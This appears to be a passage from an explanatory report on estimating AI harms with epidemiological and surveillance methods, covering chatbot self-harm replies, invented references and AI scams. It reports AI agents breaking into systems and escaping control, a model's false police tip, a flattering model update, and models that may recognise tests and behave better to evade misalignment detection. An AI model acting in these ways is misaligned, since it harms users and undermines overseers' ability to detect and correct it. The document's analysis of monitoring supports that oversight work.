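Even with good records, it takes time to distinguish a modest effect from chance. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* retrospectively analysed British patient data. After rofecoxib had been on the market for two years, the estimated increase in risk was 48%, but there were so few cases that chance could explain it. After three years, the estimate was 46% and chance was an unlikely explanation. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found a much stronger signal in European records from as early as 2000. Both studies had an advantage because the drug and the harm to check were already known.

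National or regional totals are less sensitive to a drug's harms, because most of the people counted never took it. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks at two Boston hospitals rose by 18.5% while Vioxx and Celebrex were both on sale. The excess disappeared within a month of Vioxx's withdrawal. The timing is striking, but the rise looks too large for the drugs alone to explain. If their users would otherwise have had a tenth of all heart attacks, the drugs would have had to nearly triple those users' risk to cause this rise.

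The same problem would hide many AI harms. The United States records about 49,000 suicides a year, and the total often changes by more than 1,000 from one year to the next. If chatbots caused 300 additional suicides in a year, nobody could detect them from the national total.

The method also fails if everyone is exposed at once, because nobody is left to compare them with. AI companies often release a new model to all their users within days. Researchers can then only compare the periods before and after the release, and they cannot separate the model's effects from those of anything else that changed at the same time. A company could avoid this by giving the new model to a random half of its users a month early.

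### Counting AI-written papers without identifying one

Comparing current counts with earlier trends has already worked well for measuring how much scientists use AI to write. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed this method from studies of excess deaths. They counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts and found that "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts in 2024 as earlier trends predicted. Using many such words, they estimated that AI had processed at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts. They couldn't tell which ones, because people also write "delves".

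Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned this minimum into an estimate. Their calculation for the word "these" shows how:

1. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word. The trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%, so the excess is 17 percentage points.
2. Even if AI put "these" into every abstract it worked on, a third of those abstracts would have contained it anyway. Every 100 AI-assisted abstracts therefore add at most 67 extra ones with the word.
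3. To produce 17 extra abstracts in every 100, AI must have worked on at least 17 / 0.67, or about 25 of them.

Counting the papers that contain one particular word gives only a minimum for the share written with AI assistance, because AI doesn't use that word every time. The researchers therefore counted papers that contained at least one word from a long list. Nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain one, which brings the minimum close to the true share. They estimated that 77% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance in 2025, and 89% in December of that year.

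The weak point is the expected frequency, because nobody can observe how scientists would write today if chatbots didn't exist. People may pick up words that AI overuses from reading them, or avoid them to escape suspicion. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) tests three assumptions about the expected frequency. Its main estimate is that 54% of papers in 2025 were written with AI assistance, but another assumption gives about 80%. It also finds that the excess of these words in AI-assisted papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026, so an analyst who ignored this change would underestimate recent AI use.

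Researchers can check for false alarms by applying the method where they expect no effect. Saad and Ting ran neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift" through the same calculation. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) used abstracts from 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT, so any excess must have a cause other than ChatGPT.

Only 0.81% of the astronomy papers from 2025 disclosed AI use, or about one for every 66 papers that showed a trace of it. A count based on disclosures would have missed almost all of the use.

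These studies measure AI use rather than harm. An astronomer who asks a chatbot to correct a paper's grammar counts the same as one who lets it invent a result. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, came closer to measuring harm by applying the method to an AI error. They checked 111 million references in scientific papers against databases of known publications. Some references fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, but the share that failed was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. They used the rise above the earlier level to estimate that four large collections of papers would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025.

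A case-by-case count gives a lower figure. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit that found invented references in one of every 458 biomedical papers from 2025, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one such reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection, and even 2 points is one paper in 50. Both methods show a steep rise. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured could include references that became harder to match for some other reason, while an audit that has to confirm each case could miss many.

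### From complaints to victims

The calculation that turns reported infections into a total also works for complaints. If 5% of victims complain, 1,000 complaints imply 20,000 victims (1,000 / 0.05).

The share of victims who complain has to come from a survey that asks a random sample of people whether they were victims and what they did about it. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) analysed three such surveys from 2005 to 2017. Only 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The share was around 20% for fraudulent debt relief and less than 1% for fraudulent weight-loss products, so a thousand complaints would mean about 5,000 victims of the first fraud and more than 100,000 of the second.

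Complaint rates also differ between groups. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* found substantially fewer complaints, relative to how often fraud occurs, in areas with many Black and Hispanic residents. Multiplying complaints by the same number everywhere would therefore underestimate the number of victims in those areas.

AI scams show how uncertain the result can be. The FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $632 million, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues cite. If 4.8% of victims complained, there were about 92,000 victims. However, fewer than 1% of the victims in Anderson's surveys complained to a state or federal agency, and a rate of 1% would mean 440,000 victims. But these complainants lost an average of $144,000, and people who lose that much are probably much more likely to complain. If 20% of victims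 did, there were only 22,000. None of these figures includes people who didn't realise that the scammer had used AI.

A survey can also count victims directly, without a multiplier. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, found that 15.9% of respondents had been victims of fraud in 2017, equivalent to about 40 million adults. But fraud surveys disagree widely, and Stanford Center on Longevity's *Scope of the Problem* (2016) attributes this to different samples, time periods, definitions and wording. Surveys also miss victims who don't admit what happened.

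Rare harms are especially hard to measure with surveys. If 1% of American adults wrongly said they had lost money to an AI scam, the survey estimate would include about 2.5 million people who weren't victims.

### Estimating harmful replies about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues had neither a survey nor a complaint rate for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. They combined public figures instead, mostly from OpenAI:

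1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States.
2. ChatGPT accounted for roughly 75% of visits to the main chatbots at first and 60% later. Scaling up to all chatbots gives 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent then gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
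4. From OpenAI's test results, they took the share of harmful replies as 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives 2.4 million conversations with harmful replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The harmful share therefore fell from 60% (2.4 / 4) to 33% (4 / 12), a drop of 44%.

The AI Incident Database shows the opposite trend. Its matches rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, which doubled the rate from 0.5 to 1 per million relevant conversations. If the estimate is right, the chance that a harmful conversation led to an entry more than tripled, from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 330,000, so the doubled rate does not mean that chatbots became twice as dangerous.

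Some of the assumptions behind the estimate matter much more than others for the trend:

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Chatbots fail as often in ordinary use as in OpenAI's tests | The totals could be far too high, but the trend holds if the tests exaggerate equally in both years |
| The 60% applies to all of 2024 | The result reverses if the true share that year was below 33% |
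| The 0.15% applies in both years | Harm and exposure change together, so the share stays about the same |
| Each user at risk has one relevant conversation a week | The totals change, but the share doesn't unless people with more conversations get better or worse replies |
| Other chatbots behave like ChatGPT | The fall could be much smaller, and could reverse if the others were much safer in 2024 and much worse in 2025 |
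| People use the default model | The fall shrinks if many kept using older models |

The first assumption is almost certainly wrong, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. If the true shares were a tenth as large, there would have been 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, but the share would still have fallen by 44%.

The trend depends most on the 60% figure for 2024. That figure comes from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May, and there are no figures for earlier models. Even if those models had never given a harmful reply, the share for 2024 would still be a little over 40%. The result would reverse only if GPT-4o had also behaved better in 2024 than the version OpenAI tested. That is possible, because OpenAI changed the model several times, including in April 2025, when an update made it excessively flattering.

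The improvement may also be smaller than estimated. A fall in the harmful share from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations about suicide found 52% fewer undesired answers from OpenAI's October model than from GPT-4o. With a 52% reduction, the harmful share for 2025 would be around 45% instead of 33%, which is still an improvement on 60%.

Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm total could be off by a factor of two and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5. Their model then gives a 10% probability that harm per conversation rose along with exposure, and a 32% probability that the data are too uncertain to tell whether it rose or fell. These probabilities are rough because the error factors are the researchers' own rough judgements.

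### When to decline to estimate

Their method also has rules for when to give no answer. If no public data support even a rough figure, the researchers ask experts for a plausible range, and they give no estimate if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. Their software reports no trend from a database with fewer than three full matches in either period. The AI Incident Database had only two for 2024, so its sixfold rise fails this test. The researchers used that rise only as background to the estimate from OpenAI's figures.

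The known cases are not enough to establish a trend in wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. News reports and lawsuits reveal a handful of cases a year, while seven federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023. Nobody knows how many searches state and local police run, or how many lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

The self-harm estimate passes these rules because it combines published figures rather than experts' guesses. But OpenAI's tests are such a poor guide to ordinary conversations that the true number of harmful replies could plausibly be a hundredth of the estimate. This is a strong reason for declining to give the totals of 2.4 and 4 million. It is a weaker reason for declining to give the fall in the harmful share, because such errors can cancel out when two shares are compared.

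## How good are the present systems for detecting AI harm?

Whether anyone should estimate a total from recorded harms depends on how good the records are. The CDC's guidelines list nine qualities of a good surveillance system. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are two of them. Simplicity, flexibility and acceptability concern how easy the system is to run, to adapt and to persuade people to use. The other four are:

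- Data quality, which includes completeness: the records contain the details they should.
- Representativeness: the recorded events resemble all the events in when and where they happened and whom they affected.
- Timeliness: information moves quickly from one step to the next.
- Stability: the system keeps working without failures.

Completeness here means having few blank fields, though people also use the word for the share of events that get recorded, which the CDC calls sensitivity. Blank fields can make a comparison unreliable. If 20 of 100 incident records name a particular chatbot and 40 name no system, that chatbot could account for 20 to 60 of the incidents.

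A detection system can miss nearly all harms and still find a representative sample of them. A hospital that reviews 20 random records out of 2,000 each month will find only about 1% of its harms, but over time those harms will be a fair sample of the kinds its reviewers can recognise. News databases over-represent dramatic harms.

When a detection system stops working consistently, the failure can go unnoticed for a long time. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons content, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name. A count of dangerous conversations from those months would be too low, and a reader could not tell this from the count alone.

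### From the event to the public record

The delay before a harm becomes public has three parts, which depend on different people:

- Occurrence to detection depends on how closely anyone is watching.
- Detection to report depends on whoever noticed the harm, and on any legal deadline.
- Report to publication depends on the agency or database that receives the report.

Anthropic took about ten weeks to detect its model's false police tip, another one or two weeks to tell the police, and two more days to tell the public. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the break-in of January 2026, which the company found in August and made public on 9 September.

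In the EU, the public may never see companies' reports of AI harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies must send these reports to different authorities, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them.

A delay of a few weeks makes little difference to someone studying a ten-year trend. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that officials dealing with an out-of-control AI system may need information within hours or even minutes, while incident databases can take days, weeks or months to add a case. Posts on X about an incident can appear within minutes.

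### Why the latest months look too low

Suppose a database eventually records 100 incidents from every month, but only 60% of them arrive within six months:

| Time since the month ended | Share that has arrived | Incidents on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15% | 15 |
| 3 months | 35% | 35 |
| 6 months | 60% | 60 |
| 12 months | 85% | 85 |
| 24 months | 100% | 100 |

A chart of these counts would show incidents falling steeply over the past year, even though every month had the same number. To correct for this, an analyst can divide each count by the share that usually arrives in that time:

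expected final count = incidents on record / share that usually arrives by then = 60 / 0.6 = 100

Epidemiologists used this kind of correction for AIDS in the 1980s, because many diagnoses took months to reach the national statistics. It can reverse an apparent trend. Suppose the number of incidents rises from 100 to 120 a month, and the database holds 60% of a month's incidents after six months. It will then show 72 incidents, which looks like a fall of 28% from a complete month of 100, but the corrected figure is 72 / 0.6 = 120.

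The correction is unreliable for very recent months. After one month, the database might by chance have 11 or 19 incidents instead of the expected 15. Dividing by 0.15 turns these into estimates of 73 and 127, which an analyst could easily mistake for a sharp fall or rise.

It also assumes that reports arrive as quickly as they used to. If the editors hire more staff and 80% of incidents are now reported within six months, an analyst who still divides by 0.6 will estimate 133 incidents instead of 100. The analyst has to learn the usual delays from older months. The slowest reports about recent incidents haven't arrived yet, so an average delay based only on last year's incidents would be too short.

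Even a perfect correction predicts only how many incidents the database will eventually hold, so it leaves out harms that are never recorded there.

### Hospitals that look harder find more

Patients can develop dangerous blood clots after surgery, and American health officials have used clot rates to judge hospital quality. In *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure*, Bilimoria and colleagues (2013) tested whether this was fair. They used insurance claims for nearly a million operations at about 2,800 hospitals, and divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned patients for clots.

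| Hospitals | Scans per 1,000 patients | Clots found per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter that scanned least | 32 | 5.0 |
| Quarter that scanned most | 167 | 13.5 |

The hospitals that scanned most recorded almost three times the clot rate of those that scanned least, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Hospitals with better scores for staffing, accreditation and similar features also recorded higher clot rates, although they gave preventive treatment slightly more often. This distortion is called surveillance bias, in which those who look harder for a harm appear to cause more of it.

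The hospitals that scanned least found roughly one clot for every 6 scans, and those that scanned most found one for every 12. If the hospitals that scanned most had done so only because more of their patients had equally clear symptoms, the two rates should have been closer. Those hospitals were probably also scanning patients with milder symptoms or none, and finding clots that other hospitals would have missed, some of which may never have hurt anyone.

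A ranking of AI companies by the number of incidents they disclose would have the same flaw. Suppose company A's agents cause 40 incidents and its staff find 30 of them, while company B's agents cause 200 and its staff find 10. If both disclose everything they find, A will look three times as dangerous as B, although B's agents caused five times as many incidents. The ranking would also give A a reason to search less.

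Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its agents, and it found a fourth, from months earlier, when it searched more transcripts. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These counts can't show how much more dangerous one company's agents are than the other's, because an agent can escape control without breaking into anything. The companies may also have run different numbers of tests and searched their logs with different care.

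A fair comparison would need a shared definition of an incident, the number of runs each company searched, and a test of what share of incidents each search finds. For example, an auditor might plant 100 incidents in each company's logs, of which company A finds 75 and company B finds 5. If A had reported 30 real incidents and B had reported 10, the estimated totals would be 30 / 0.75 = 40 for A and 10 / 0.05 = 200 for B. This assumes that planted incidents are as hard to find as real ones, but even a rough test would put the two companies in the right order.

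### What makes deployed AI hard to monitor

Companies don't agree on what to search for or how. NIST, the US standards agency, asked people who build, use and evaluate AI about the obstacles to monitoring it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops in spring 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

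Participants complained that monitoring has no trusted standards. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others didn't know what to do after finding an anomaly. The EU AI Act requires some developers to monitor their systems after release but, as Mengesha and colleagues note, doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

Monitors also often lack "ground truth", a reliable record of which outputs were wrong, because it can be slow or expensive to get. Information about a single AI system can be scattered among its developer, the company that hosts it and the business that uses it. Employees sometimes use AI through personal accounts, which their employer can't see. User feedback doesn't fill these gaps, because many people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

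Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. A company might carefully count insults, which software can recognise, but neglect wrong medicine doses, which are harder to recognise and more dangerous.

Rao and colleagues collected opinions and didn't measure how well any monitoring system works. The number of comments about a problem doesn't show how serious it is. Some obstacles may have shrunk since the workshops. Participants worried about the cost of monitoring and whether human reviewers could keep up, but in 2026 Anthropic used software and Claude to search 481 million transcripts. But that search looked for signs of internet access, which are much easier to recognise than a wrong answer.

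### METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods

Companies also search for dangers that haven't yet caused harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers, among other risks, whether its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend (misalignment). Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. It argued that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that its tests and experience make severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most remaining cases.

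Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. If they are right, the risk could grow as the models become more capable, even if Anthropic's precautions stay the same.

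They also called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The company learns very little from a clean result if its tests have low sensitivity, meaning that they miss most misaligned models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, but only to about 7% if they catch 30%.

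One reason the tests might miss misalignment is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. METR (2026) raised this problem in March, when its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about how sensitive the misalignment tests were. Anthropic accepts the problem in its August report, which lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

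METR's October review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report but had no other access to the company's data, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but they couldn't search the logs for evidence that Anthropic had missed. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

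Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither. Its feedback before publication led to minor changes but didn't alter METR's conclusions. Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

METR had wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which covered a different risk, that AI could speed up AI research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the redactions mattered. METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because the two reviews cover different risks, comparing them can't show how much METR's October verdict would have changed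 with wider access.

### How four kinds of system compare

The table applies the criteria to the main sources of evidence on AI harm and to aviation's automatic systems. "Unknown" means that nobody appears to have published a measurement.

| Criterion | News-based databases | Legally required AI reports | AI companies' monitoring | Aviation's automatic detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Very low for harmful chatbot replies about self-harm | Unknown | Unknown overall; Anthropic's first search found 3 of 4 known break-ins | Unknown for all dangerous events |
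| Positive predictive value | 3 separate cases among 77 OECD matches about self-harm | Unknown | Unknown | Low for the widest limits near Washington; exact figure unknown |
| Completeness of records | Technical causes often missing | No mileage for self-driving cars; otherwise unknown | Detailed logs, but users' later harms mostly missing | Detailed flight data, but crew behaviour mostly missing |
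| Timeliness | Average of 170 days for 75 self-driving-car incidents | Unknown; legal deadlines mostly run from discovery | Weeks to seven months before Anthropic detected known cases | Seconds for cockpit warnings; unknown for flight recordings |
| Representativeness | Poor; favours dramatic events and English-language news | Poor for AI as a whole; covers few kinds of system | Limited to a company's own stored records | Uneven; 33 of 94 US airlines surveyed in 2011 analysed flight recordings |
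| Stability | A data-collection problem reduced intake in 2022 | Unknown | Eleven-month classifier gap at Anthropic | Unknown |

The "very low" in the first row would hold even if the figure of 4 million harmful conversations for 2025 were 100 times too high. The AI Incident Database would then have only one match for every 3,300 harmful conversations.

News databases have fewer unknowns than legally required reports because anyone can examine the databases, so the gaps in the legal column don't mean that the reports are worse. A government could fill two of those gaps without naming any company, by publishing how many reports it receives and how long after each incident they arrive. To measure the reports' sensitivity, it would also have to inspect some companies' logs for incidents that they should have reported.

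Aviation's detection systems also miss events. Their main advantage is that analysts can apply a different limit to the same recordings and find events the old limit missed, as they did with the Washington radar data after the collision. AI companies could do this with stored transcripts, as Anthropic did when it tested newer monitors on its old logs.
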